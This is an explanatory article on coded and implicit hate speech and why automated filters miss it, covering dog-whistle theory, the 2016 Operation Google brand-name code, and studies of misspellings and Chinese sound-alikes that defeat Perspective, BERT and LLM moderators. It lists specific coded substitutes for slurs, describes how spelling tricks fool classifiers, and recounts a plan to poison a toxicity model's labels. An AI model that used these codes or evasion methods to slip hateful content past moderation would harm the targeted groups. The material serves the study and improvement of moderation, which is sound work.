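# Implicit, Coded and Evolving Hate Speech and the AI Filters Meant to Catch It

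## What coded hate speech is and how automated filters read text

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a protected trait such as race, religion, sex or sexuality. Social media platforms carry far more posts than their staff could read, so they use software to look for hate speech: lists of banned words, statistical models trained on labelled examples and, more recently, large language models. Some people try to evade this software with coded hate speech. They replace a slur with a brand name, an emoji, a misspelling or a harmless-sounding phrase, and switch to another substitute once outsiders recognize it. Coded hate speech is a type of implicit hate speech, which contains no slur or open attack and leaves the reader to infer its meaning.

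Hate speech has no universal definition, even in international law. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. Platforms write their own rules and argue over the wording. Researchers differ too. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, noted that some messages one research team labelled hate speech were merely derogatory or offensive by the standards of two others.

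### Explicit and implicit abuse

Waseem and colleagues sorted abusive language, which includes hate speech and bullying, by its target and by how explicit it is. Abuse is directed if it targets a specific person or entity, and generalized if it targets a whole category of people. It is explicit if its wording has a clear potential to be abusive, as a racial slur does, and implicit if ambiguous terms, sarcasm or a lack of hateful words obscure the abuse. They compare the distinction between explicit and implicit abuse to the one between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, its associations in a culture.

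The table gives a mild example of each combination. The directed remarks come from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), and the example about lawns comes from Waseem and colleagues.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" | "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" |
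| Generalized | A slur for an ethnic group, with a call to drive its members out | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

"Them" in the last example refers to an ethnic group, but a reader who sees the sentence alone cannot be sure of that. Human annotators have the same trouble. Waseem and colleagues cite a bullying study whose annotators agreed 93% of the time, while studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech reached only about 0.60 to 0.80 on kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the scales differ, the figures are only roughly comparable. They attribute the gap to bullying having a victim the annotator can identify, whereas hate speech often has a diffuse target and a contested definition.

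Implicit hate takes several overlapping forms. A dog whistle has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for insiders. In an example from *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to many listeners and "Jewish" to a few. A euphemism describes something harsh in mild words. To outsiders, the Swedish word *återvandring* ("re-migration") suggests a voluntary return, while to insiders it suggests deportation, according to *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025). An altered spelling changes a word's letters but keeps its sound, like the "Joos" that Risius recorded in replies to a post on X in *Substitution* (2024).

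A coined slur is a new word made to insult. "Wuhanvirus" is a similar but milder word that blames a place, and through it a people, for a disease. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) counts a post with that word as implicit abuse because a reader needs to know about the COVID-19 pandemic to see the insult. Stereotypes, such as the remark about lawns, and irony need no special word. An example of irony from Waseem and colleagues praises someone's breathtaking intelligence, and readers can recognize it as irony only if they know the writer was responding to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer.

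### How a dog whistle works

*Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) traces the political sense of "dog whistle" to a 1988 remark in the *Washington Post* about how respondents to opinion polls sometimes heard something in a question that the researchers did not.

Mendelsohn and colleagues explain how coded speech works, drawing on a 2018 account by the linguists Henderson and McCready. When a speaker says "cosmopolitan", the word carries a literal message and a clue to the speaker's persona, the social identity he presents. Insiders, who know the word from antisemitic talk, recognize both and infer "Jewish". The out-group, everyone who does not know the code, recognizes only the literal message. If somebody objects, the speaker says that he meant only the literal message.

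*Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (McCready, 2020) divides dog whistles into identifying and enriching ones. An identifying dog whistle only signals who the speaker is. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", a phrase that evangelical Christians associate with Jesus. On McCready's reading, the phrase signaled to them that Bush was one of them but added nothing to the meaning of his statement. An enriching dog whistle also changes the message. When Representative Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 of a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities", every listener heard a claim about places inside cities, and some also heard a claim about African American neighborhoods. Listeners have to recognize the speaker's persona before they can understand the added meaning.

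The theory has a mathematical form. Write *p* for a persona and *m* for a message. The listener updates by Bayes' rule:

P(*p* | *m*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*)

The left side is the listener's belief about the speaker after hearing the message. It depends on the listener's earlier belief, P(*p*), and on how likely a speaker with that persona is to use those words, P(*m* | *p*). Insiders and outsiders estimate P(*m* | *p*) differently.

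Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an insider and an outsider both start with a 20% belief that a speaker is antisemitic, or odds of 1 to 4. The insider thinks antisemites use the phrase sixteen times as often as other people, so hearing it raises the odds to 16 to 4, or 80%. The outsider thinks everyone uses it equally often and stays at 20%. In McCready's model, the speaker adds up each listener's approval or disapproval of the persona, weighted by these beliefs. The model also counts the speaker's own preferences, which this example leaves out. If the insider's approval is worth +1 and the outsider's disapproval −1, the coded phrase scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An open slur, which takes both listeners to 80%, scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, as does a neutral phrase. The coded phrase loses this advantage if there is only one listener or if the whole audience knows the code.

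McCready uses short dialogues to test whether a hostile meaning is part of an expression's conventional meaning, which affects whether a speaker can deny it. A speaker who calls Angela Merkel by a slur for Germans cannot coherently add that he has nothing against Germans, but one who says that someone is "on welfare", and is then asked what he has against social programs, can coherently answer "nothing". The hostile meaning is therefore part of the slur's conventional meaning but not part of what "welfare" conventionally means. It does not follow from literal content alone either, since "downtown neighborhoods" refers to much the same places as "inner city" but does not work as a dog whistle. A filter can search for the exact wording of a dog whistle, but people also use that wording with no hidden meaning.

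Dog whistles give speakers only partial cover. McCready lists the risk that the wrong listener will detect the message as one of their core properties. In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2026) cautions that a dog whistle's success also depends on the audience's biases, racial resentment and cultural background.

Saul's account fits less neatly into a division between insiders and outsiders. She distinguishes overt dog whistles, which part of the audience is meant to understand, from covert ones, which affect people who do not notice them. Her evidence includes a 2005 survey experiment that asked Americans whether to spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programs. The question mentioned "violent criminals" for half of them and "violent inner city criminals" for the other half. Respondents' answers were related to their racial attitudes only when the question included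 "inner city", and they did not need to know a code for those words to affect them.

People can also pass on a dog whistle without knowing it. Saul provisionally defines an unintentional dog whistle as an unwitting use of words or images that would be a dog whistle if done on purpose, and that has the same effect. In 1988 George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on furlough. The advertisement ran briefly in a small area, but news programs then showed it repeatedly in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul sees no reason to think that most of those journalists meant to appeal to racial attitudes. She calls such repetitions amplifier dogwhistles and does not hold the people who make them responsible for the original. By the same reasoning, a moderator who finds a coded term in a post does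 not yet know what its author intended.

### The life of a coded term

A coined code may have an arbitrary or sound-based link to the group it names, or it may build on a stereotype. Arbitrary codes are hard for outsiders to guess, but newcomers to the in-group have to learn them. Hostile readers can work out a code based on a stereotype without being taught it, but so can attentive critics.

Boholm and colleagues followed the spread of three Swedish terms between the discussion forums Flashback and Familjeliv ("Family life") from 2010 to 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant undertone, while Familjeliv is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. For each quarter, the researchers measured how closely the contexts of a term resembled those of the blunt words that survey respondents had substituted for it, such as "deportation" for "re-migration". Changes on Flashback helped predict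 later changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. The researchers describe this as partial support for a spread from Flashback to Familjeliv. The pattern does not prove that one forum influenced the other, and two of the terms were so rare on Familjeliv that the researchers had to fill in missing quarters. "Globalist" averaged about 48 uses per million words on Flashback and 2.5 on Familjeliv.

Publicly calling out a code can end its usefulness. Late in the 1988 campaign, Jesse Jackson called the Horton advertisement racist. Saul, citing the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, writes that until then greater exposure to the advertisement had made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, and that the link began to weaken once race was openly discussed. Other codes stay in use after they become widely known. Waseem and colleagues cited triple parentheses around a name as a known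 antisemitic mark in 2017, and Risius still found the mark in replies on X in 2024. It no longer hides much, but it still identifies and mocks a target in front of a friendly audience.

*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes the life cycle of dogwhistles as a rise and a decline, and treats their utility as a trade-off among expected benefit, deniability, sensitivity and specificity. In the usual statistical sense of the last two terms, a sensitive code reaches most insiders and a specific one reaches few outsiders. It is hard to achieve both, because insiders miss a term that is disguised too well, and outsiders and filters notice one that is too plain.

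The posts that Risius collected repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories about control of the music industry, Hollywood and the banks, but named the Chinese instead of Jews. The posters used the most recognisable stereotypes so that readers would understand. Some readers spelled out what the posts meant, and others corrected a detail in the picture, which helped the post reach more people. A detector that looks for the name of the expected target would miss such posts, even though their stereotypes are old and familiar.

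### One sentence in three filters

Mendelsohn and colleagues give "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" as an example of a sentence with a possible antisemitic meaning. Different kinds of filters handle it differently.

A keyword filter flags any text that contains an item on a fixed list. It typically converts the text to lowercase, splits it into words and compares each word with the list. None of the seven words is a slur, so the sentence passes. The operator could add "cosmopolitan", but the filter would then also flag travel writing and cocktail menus. A misspelling also passes unless the list contains it or the program corrects it. Waseem and colleagues thought word lists were well suited to detecting explicit abuse, but warned that members of targeted groups also use some of the same words among themselves (reclaimed slurs). They judged that a specific word list may prove impractical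 for implicit abuse, though a partial one could help researchers find more terms.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into classes such as hateful and not hateful. Modern classifiers usually split a sentence into words or pieces of words, turn each piece into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it elsewhere (an embedding), and combine these into a score. A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and the system flags any text that scores higher. Some classifiers use short runs of letters as clues, which helps with altered spellings but does little for "cosmopolitan", which is spelled normally. Waseem and colleagues warned that embeddings may fail when a word has both a dominant and a subversive meaning, because the harmless uses outnumber the hateful ones.

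Mendelsohn and colleagues observed the failure when they replaced the name of the group in hateful messages with a dog whistle. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, consistently rated the altered messages far less toxic. Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who measure toxicity.

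Part of the weakness comes from the training examples. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) points out that researchers who collect posts by searching for known abusive words will not get a representative sample of implicit abuse. The 2022 paper that discussed "wuhanvirus" compared two datasets with shared pandemic vocabulary and found that 85% of the abusive posts in one were explicit, compared with 8% in the other. Training a classifier on the first dataset gives it few examples of the implicit abuse that makes up most of the abuse in the second. Tone can also mislead a classifier. The National Communication Association's *The plausible deniability playbook* (2025) summarises research on X posts that present white nationalist content in seemingly positive messages, which lack the negative wording that often marks explicit abuse.

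An LLM moderator is a large language model used to judge whether a text breaks a policy. It receives the policy, the post and sometimes the surrounding thread, and generates a verdict, often with a reason. Its training data may well include articles that explain "cosmopolitan" as a code for Jews, so it can recognise the hidden meaning where a word list cannot. It has less information about codes newer than its training data. Results also depend on the prompt. GPT-3, an early model, recognised many more hidden meanings when Mendelsohn and colleagues defined dog whistles in the prompt and hinted at a secret sense. Boholm and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which several newer models identified dog whistles with high accuracy. A model that can recognise a code can also wrongly flag a writer who simply meant "worldly".

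All three filters often lack knowledge of the speaker, which is central to McCready's explanation. Waseem and colleagues proposed adding information about the people involved, and Risius wants detectors to rely less on group names and more on the conversation and on mismatches between text and image. The drawback of using the author's identity is that a filter may allow a sentence from one account but not from another.

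### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose a filter processes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful: 85 openly and 15 in code. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Coded hate | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All posts | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of hateful posts that the filter catches (70 of 100, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (70 of 115, or about 61%). Lowering the score threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, because more posts clear it.

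Precision depends heavily on how common hateful posts are. If only 1% of 100,000 posts were hateful, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 700 hateful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 12%.

A filter's recall depends on how much of the hate in the test is explicit. The filter in the table catches 80% of the explicit posts and about 13% of the coded ones. Its overall recall reaches 70% only because 85 of the 100 hateful posts are explicit, the same proportion as in the first of the two pandemic datasets. The second dataset has 8 explicit posts for every 92 implicit ones. With that mix, the filter's recall would be about 19%, assuming it caught all implicit posts at the same rate as coded ones.

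## How Operation Google replaced slurs with brand names in 2016

Users of the message board 4chan began the Operation Google campaign in September 2016, just after Google's Jigsaw unit announced software for finding abusive comments. Participants wrote "Google" in place of a slur for Black people and "Skype" in place of one for Jews, and used other everyday words for other groups. One research team measured how far the code spread, and another tested whether a simple classifier could tell hateful uses of "Skype" from ordinary ones.

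### From parentheses to brand names

Earlier that year, antisemites on Twitter were marking Jews by putting three pairs of parentheses around their names. The mark, called the echo, began in 2014 on an antisemitic podcast, according to Time. In 2016 people used it to target journalists, including Jonathan Weisman and Julia Ioffe, who had written critically about Donald or Melania Trump. A browser extension automatically added the parentheses to names on a list of more than 8,000, until Google removed the extension from its store in June.

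CBS News' *Neo-Nazis tag (((Jews))) on Twitter as hate speech, politics collide* explained that the mark was hard to search for because most search engines ignore punctuation, and a search for it on Twitter produced an error message. A keyword filter that strips punctuation before comparing words also misses the mark. On 6 June the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, announced that it was adding the mark to its database of hate symbols. In the ADL (2016) press release, its chief executive compared the mark to antisemitic graffiti on a building. Some Jews and their supporters then put the parentheses around their own names in solidarity, so the mark alone no longer showed that a writer was hostile.

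On 20 September 2016 Jigsaw announced Conversation AI, a research project with the *New York Times* and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to the announcement, *New York Times and Jigsaw Partner to Scale Moderation Platform* (2016), *Times* staff read every comment before publication, so the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Poynter (2016) reported that 14 moderators handled about 11,000 comments a day. Jigsaw wanted to use machine learning to speed up their work. An early version of the system relied heavily on individual words. The New Statesman reported that when a *Wired* journalist entered a vulgar idiom meaning "I'm serious", it scored 98 out of 100 for personal attack.

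The 4chan post that apparently started the campaign was titled "RIP alt-right trolls, SkyNet is coming for you", according to Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*. SkyNet is the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and the alt-right was a loose far-right movement, active mostly online. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) dates the thread that proposed the code to 22 September, while Mic's *4chan's new racist code* dates the full word list to 21 September.

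Besides "Google" and "Skype", the list used "Yahoo" for Mexicans, "Bing" for Chinese people and "Skittle" for Muslims. The Jewish Chronicle noted that "Skype" sounds like an antisemitic slur. "Skittle" came from an image Donald Trump Jr. posted two days before the list appeared, which compared Syrian refugees to a bowl of sweets in which a few are deadly.

### Hiding from the filter and sabotaging it

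Many reporters described the code as a way to post slurs without punishment, including Kantrowitz in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* and The Next Web in *Racists are using these code-words online to avoid censorship* (2016). The Jewish Chronicle explained that the far right had picked words too common for software to track.

Participants also wanted to make Google's filter censor Google's own name. In *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, Couts wrote that they did not, at least initially, intend the code to be secret. The plan was for many people to use "google" as a slur. If human labellers recognized those posts as hateful, a model trained on the labels would associate the word with hate and give higher scores to harmless comments about the company. Some 4chan users cited as a precedent Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that people had manipulated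 into racist output earlier that year.

The two aims conflict. A code hides a slur only while moderators and labellers fail to recognize it, but the sabotage required them to recognize it and label it as hateful. Publicity therefore helped the sabotage but made the code worse at hiding slurs. Some participants doubted that the sabotage would work, because a model could use the surrounding words to tell whether the name meant the company or was a slur. According to the New Statesman, they hoped instead to take revenge by turning the brand name into a slur. Other 4chan users opposed the whole campaign, calling it self-censorship or simply stupid.

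The sabotage also had no obvious way to reach the model. Jigsaw had announced partnerships with the *Times* and Wikimedia, but not with 4chan or Twitter. Quartz reported that only the *Times* website was using the software, and that Google's search engine was not.

Couts and Quartz assured readers that the software could largely distinguish the two senses by context, but neither cited a test. Jigsaw's researchers were more cautious. They warned on the Conversation AI website that their models could not detect patterns of toxicity that were new to them, and the new use of "google" was such a pattern.

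Many of the coded posts appeared on Twitter, which had its own moderation system. When Mic asked how users should report the code, a Twitter spokesperson sent links to the company's abuse policy and to an online encyclopedia's entry on Operation Google. The policy already prohibited attacks on people for their race or religion, whatever words the attacker used, but moderators still had to find the posts.

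### How far the code spread

Hine and colleagues had been collecting posts from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, since 30 June, so they could compare the campaign with normal activity. On 22 September, "google" appeared at more than five times its usual rate and "Skype" at almost twice. The burst had died down by 26 September, but both words remained somewhat more common than before, and the researchers concluded that the new meanings seemed to have entered the board's vocabulary.

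Use of the two original slurs did not visibly change. Moderation on /pol/ is lax, so its users had little reason to give up the old words. The counts include every sense of "google" and "Skype", so some of the burst may have come from people discussing the company or the campaign.

To measure the effect on Twitter, Hine and colleagues searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five hashtags associated with the campaign. The hashtags first appeared on 22 September and peaked the next day, when the most popular one occurred in only 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets. That suggests roughly 500 tweets across all of Twitter, which they remark is somewhat at odds with the amount of press coverage. Much of that coverage came later. Alex Goldman, a podcast host, shared the code on Twitter on 1 October, in a post that Koren reproduced, and The Next Web published its article the following day.

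The hashtag count underestimates the code's use, because people could write "googles" or "skypes" without a hashtag. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words themselves and found that hateful use rose sharply in the first week of October, peaking around 4 October. They linked the peak to the second presidential debate, but that debate was on 9 October. The peak came three days after Goldman's post, so the publicity may have contributed to it, though the timing alone cannot prove this.

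### Telling two meanings apart

Magu and colleagues collected over a million tweets containing the code words, from 23 September to 18 October, and reduced them to about 250,000 unique tweets in English. They labelled 1,999 of these by hand, 1,048 as hateful and 951 as benign. A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word for a community and appeared to target that community. One tweet warned a racist that people now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant. The researchers labelled it benign, although it used the words in their coded sense.

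The team first reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed punctuation, rare words and very common ones such as "the". They then represented each tweet as a "bag of words", a checklist of which remaining words it contains, ignoring their order and how often each one occurs. They trained a support vector machine on these lists. In its linear form, this classifier gives every word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the words in a tweet, and assigns the tweet to one class if the total exceeds a cut-off. Training chooses weights that separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible, while allowing some errors.

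A classifier can't rely much on the code word itself, since it occurs in both hateful and benign tweets. It has to use the other words to tell the two meanings apart. In "I skype my mom everyday", "mom" suggests an ordinary call. Words such as "gas", "destroy", "war" and "white" were more common in the hateful tweets, as were triple parentheses and the hashtags #AltRight and #MAGA. "Gas" almost always appeared in a call to murder Jews.

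Each of these clues was weak. The strongest, #MAGA, had a correlation of only 0.149 with the hateful label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many people also used this campaign slogan in tweets with no coded slur, and its value as a clue could change after the election. Some hateful tweets had none of the ten most strongly correlated terms. One described a zombie attack in which most of the zombies were "googles" and the scientists who released them were "skypes". A person who knows the code understands the insult immediately, but few of the tweet's individual words are openly hostile. Counter-speech causes false positives, because a tweet that exposes the code can contain several code words and the word "racist".

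To test the classifier, the team used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled tweets into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The results were:

| | Classified as hateful | Classified as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 873 | 175 |
| Benign tweets | 236 | 715 |

The classifier labeled 1,588 of the 1,999 tweets correctly, an accuracy of 79.4%. Its recall was 0.833 (873 of 1,048), but it mislabeled about one in four benign tweets (236 of 951, a false positive rate of 0.248). These results are still good for a method that ignores word order, and they support the journalists' claim that context can help.

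The researchers also ran the classifier on 23,401 more tweets to find accounts that often used the code. They judged four flagged tweets per account to be the best threshold but published no error rate for the resulting list. With a false positive rate of 0.248 and independent errors, an account with ten harmless tweets about Skype would have about a 22% chance of getting at least four flags. Errors on one person's tweets are probably not independent, because people repeat themselves, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

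The team examined the accounts on the list and found no new code words. They planned to automate the search, a problem later researchers approached with embeddings.

### The cost of flagging or banning an ordinary word

Magu and colleagues kept labelling tweets until the hateful and non-hateful classes were roughly equal, so about half of the test set was hateful. Their classifier's precision of 0.787 applies to that mix. They did not report what share of all tweets with "Google" or "Skype" used the coded sense, but it is likely far smaller than half because the words are so common.

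If *b* is the share of uses that are coded, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies the measured rates to 100,000 uses of a word. The shares of 1% and 10% are assumptions.

| | 1% of uses coded | 10% of uses coded |
|---|---|---|
| Coded uses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Coded uses flagged | 833 | 8,330 |
| Harmless uses flagged | 24,552 | 22,320 |
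| Flagged uses that are hateful | about 3% | about 27% |

If 1% of tweets containing the word were hateful, a moderator would have to read about 30 flagged tweets to find a hateful one, compared with about 100 tweets picked at random from those containing the word. The classifier could therefore help sort posts for human review, but automatic deletion would remove mostly harmless posts. For half of the flagged tweets to be hateful, with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 24.8% to about 0.8%.

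Banning the word "Google" would have caught every coded use that was spelled normally, but it would also have blocked every harmless use. If 1% of posts containing the word were hateful, the operator would have removed 99 harmless posts for each hateful one, and people using the code could have switched to another word the same day. The ban would also have given the campaign's participants the self-censorship they wanted.

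Hine and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they measured open hate speech on /pol/. They searched for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of more than 1,000 hateful words. One entry, "india", was a variant of a term used in Mexico, but in their data it would mostly have matched the name of the country. They deleted it and a few other ambiguous entries. Deleting such terms avoids counting harmless posts as hateful, but it also means missing some hateful ones. The brand names in Operation Google would have required the same choice.

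### From Conversation AI to the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw and Wikimedia published early results from their collaboration in October 2016. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a classifier for personal attacks on more than 100,000 hand-labelled Wikipedia comments, then used it to score 63 million more. By their measures, it performed as well as the combined judgment of three crowd-workers. That is a high standard for attacks that ordinary readers notice, but crowd-workers will also miss coded attacks if they don't know the code.

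In February 2017 Google and Jigsaw released the project's models to publishers through the Perspective API. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explained that Perspective scored a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation. Corrections from users could improve later scores. In principle, saboteurs could influence a model more directly through such corrections than through posts on 4chan. The developers advised against using the service for automated moderation because it made too many errors, but suggested that it could help human moderators choose what to review.

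In June 2017 the *New York Times* launched Moderator, a comment moderation system that used Jigsaw's machine learning (Roberts, 2017, *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI*). By September, critics were warning that the technology could promote the racism and sexism it was supposed to reduce (Roberts, 2017, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*). Jigsaw's early evaluations had found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Because the names of groups often appear in abuse, a model can learn to treat the names themselves as signs of abuse. Operation Google's participants had hoped to create the same type of error for a company's name.

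Perspective nevertheless became a standard tool. In 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. They attribute its popularity partly to its being free, fast and easy to use, and partly to researchers wanting to compare their results with earlier work.

Perspective's design left the problems of 2016 largely unsolved. It still scored each text without its context, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it systematically missed implicit hate speech. Jigsaw also scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 had meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the same score would mean only about a 4% chance on a forum where 1 comment in 100 is toxic.

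Filters need retraining to recognize new slurs and codes, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective over time. But it did not give users a fixed version to return to or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored a widely used set of prompts with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Researchers who compared scores from different years could therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in the text.

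Conversation AI no longer appears to be active. An undated entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide lists the project as "put to rest". Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective or for larger quotas after February 2026, ahead of the service's closure at the end of the year. In its closure notice, Jigsaw said that AI had advanced and demand for a standalone tool had fallen. It will not directly help users move to another service.

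Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare new systems with it. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Detoxify, which they describe as the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets published by Jigsaw and therefore reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are LLM moderators, so an operator can change their policy without retraining them, but must then decide what counts as abuse and keep a record of each version.

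## What tests on altered spellings and sound-alikes show

In Operation Google, people hid slurs behind correctly spelled words. Others change a slur's spelling or replace it with something that sounds like it. Researchers have tested filters on such disguises collected from online posts. In one English test, Perspective caught 81% of toxic texts in standard spelling but 67% of the same texts when disguised. In a Chinese test, the language model with the best overall score missed 46% of the disguised insults. Filters can catch some of these disguises by restoring the spelling or comparing sounds, but neither method helps with an ordinary word that has a second, hateful meaning.

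### How a model reads a misspelled word

A tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, for a model. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from strings that occur often in a large body of text. A common word therefore usually has its own token, while the tokenizer has to assemble a rare word from several. The model then looks up each token's embedding.

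A tokenizer might split "morons" into "moron" and "s". If someone types a zero for the second "o", the tokenizer might produce "mor", "0" and "ns" instead. The embeddings of these pieces reflect the other words and numbers they appear in, so what the classifier learned about "moron" no longer applies directly. It may still flag the sentence because of the other words, or because the same misspelling was common in its training data. A human reader hardly notices the change because the zero looks like an "o" and the word still sounds the same.

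How a program prepares text before tokenization also matters. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers built on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The version of BERT they used removed accent marks automatically, but RoBERTa did not. When a program added accents to abusive texts that each classifier had judged correctly, the RoBERTa classifiers misjudged 99% to 100% of them, and the BERT classifiers 1% to 13%. Removing the accents first reduced RoBERTa's figure to 5% to 17%.

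Researchers had noticed the weakness years earlier. In 2017, shortly after Perspective's release, Hosseini and colleagues showed that small spelling changes could greatly lower a toxic sentence's score. In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate speech models from earlier research. Each did well mainly on data like its training data, and small changes to the text misled all of them. Models that worked with characters were misled less than those that worked with whole words. In both studies the researchers devised the changes themselves, so neither showed how filters would handle the disguises people use in practice.

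### Disguises that people wrote online

To find such disguises, Le and colleagues searched more than 18 million texts from nine datasets, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and search queries, for words that sound alike but are spelled differently. They started with Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. They extended it to recognize characters that look alike, and limited how many single-character edits could separate two spellings. They found more than 600,000 altered spellings, most of them of inoffensive words.

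Misspellings generated by rule are often unlike those that people write. TextBugger, a program meant to imitate human typing errors, produced 244 variants of five offensive words, only about half of which had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. For a longer list of offensive words, 7% of TextBugger's variants appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, compared with 56% of the spellings Le and colleagues had found elsewhere. A filter's score on generated misspellings may therefore be a poor measure of how well it works on real posts.

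The team then altered randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments and ran them through Perspective. Its score fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each sentence, and to 0.82 when they altered half. It fell to 0.12 when a program selected the most damaging alterations, including some generated by rule. The random test is probably closer to everyday posting, although few people misspell half of a sentence. The team calls the score precision, but it is most likely recall, because all 200 comments were toxic and precision would have been 1 no matter how many the filter missed.

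Ye, Le and Lee (2025), in *NoisyHate*, built a dataset of disguised spellings that people had written and checked. An earlier version, *NoisyHate* (2023), has 1,339 pairs of toxic texts, one in standard spelling and one disguised. Perspective caught 81.4% of the standard texts and 67.2% of the disguised ones, a difference of about 190 texts. A BERT classifier caught only 55.7% of the disguised texts. The test contains no harmless texts, so it does not measure how many innocent misspellings either system would flag.

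### Sound-alikes in Chinese

Many Chinese characters sound the same or differ only in tone. A writer can replace a character in an insult with a sound-alike, so the tokenizer receives ordinary characters with their own meanings. One comment literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy".

The comment comes from PCR-ToxiCN, a dataset that Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected by hand from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for *Lost in Pronunciation*. Its 250 offensive and 250 harmless comments all contain a sound-based replacement, so a filter that flagged every replacement would be wrong half the time. People also use these replacements harmlessly, as jokes or by accident. For example, "88" sounds like "bye-bye". Three native speakers labelled the comments, and the researchers left out any that might be unclear without context.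 Much of the offensive half consists of personal insults, so the dataset tests how well filters detect disguised abuse in general, not only hate speech.

Guo and colleagues tested seven language models and tried different prompts with some of them. For one prompt, they added pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, without tone marks. The table gives results for three of the models. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high.

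| Model and prompt | Offensive comments caught (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 109 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 93 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, with pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard prompt | 131 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning | 101 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with pinyin | 145 | 39 | 0.668 |
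| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 0.672 |

Asking GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step made them miss more. In its reasoning about the comment on the building, GPT-4o called it an ordinary statement and claimed that it contained no offensive sound-alikes. The extra steps let the model justify the literal reading at greater length but did not help it find the hidden one. Reasoning does not always hurt, though, since o3-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, had the highest F1 of all.

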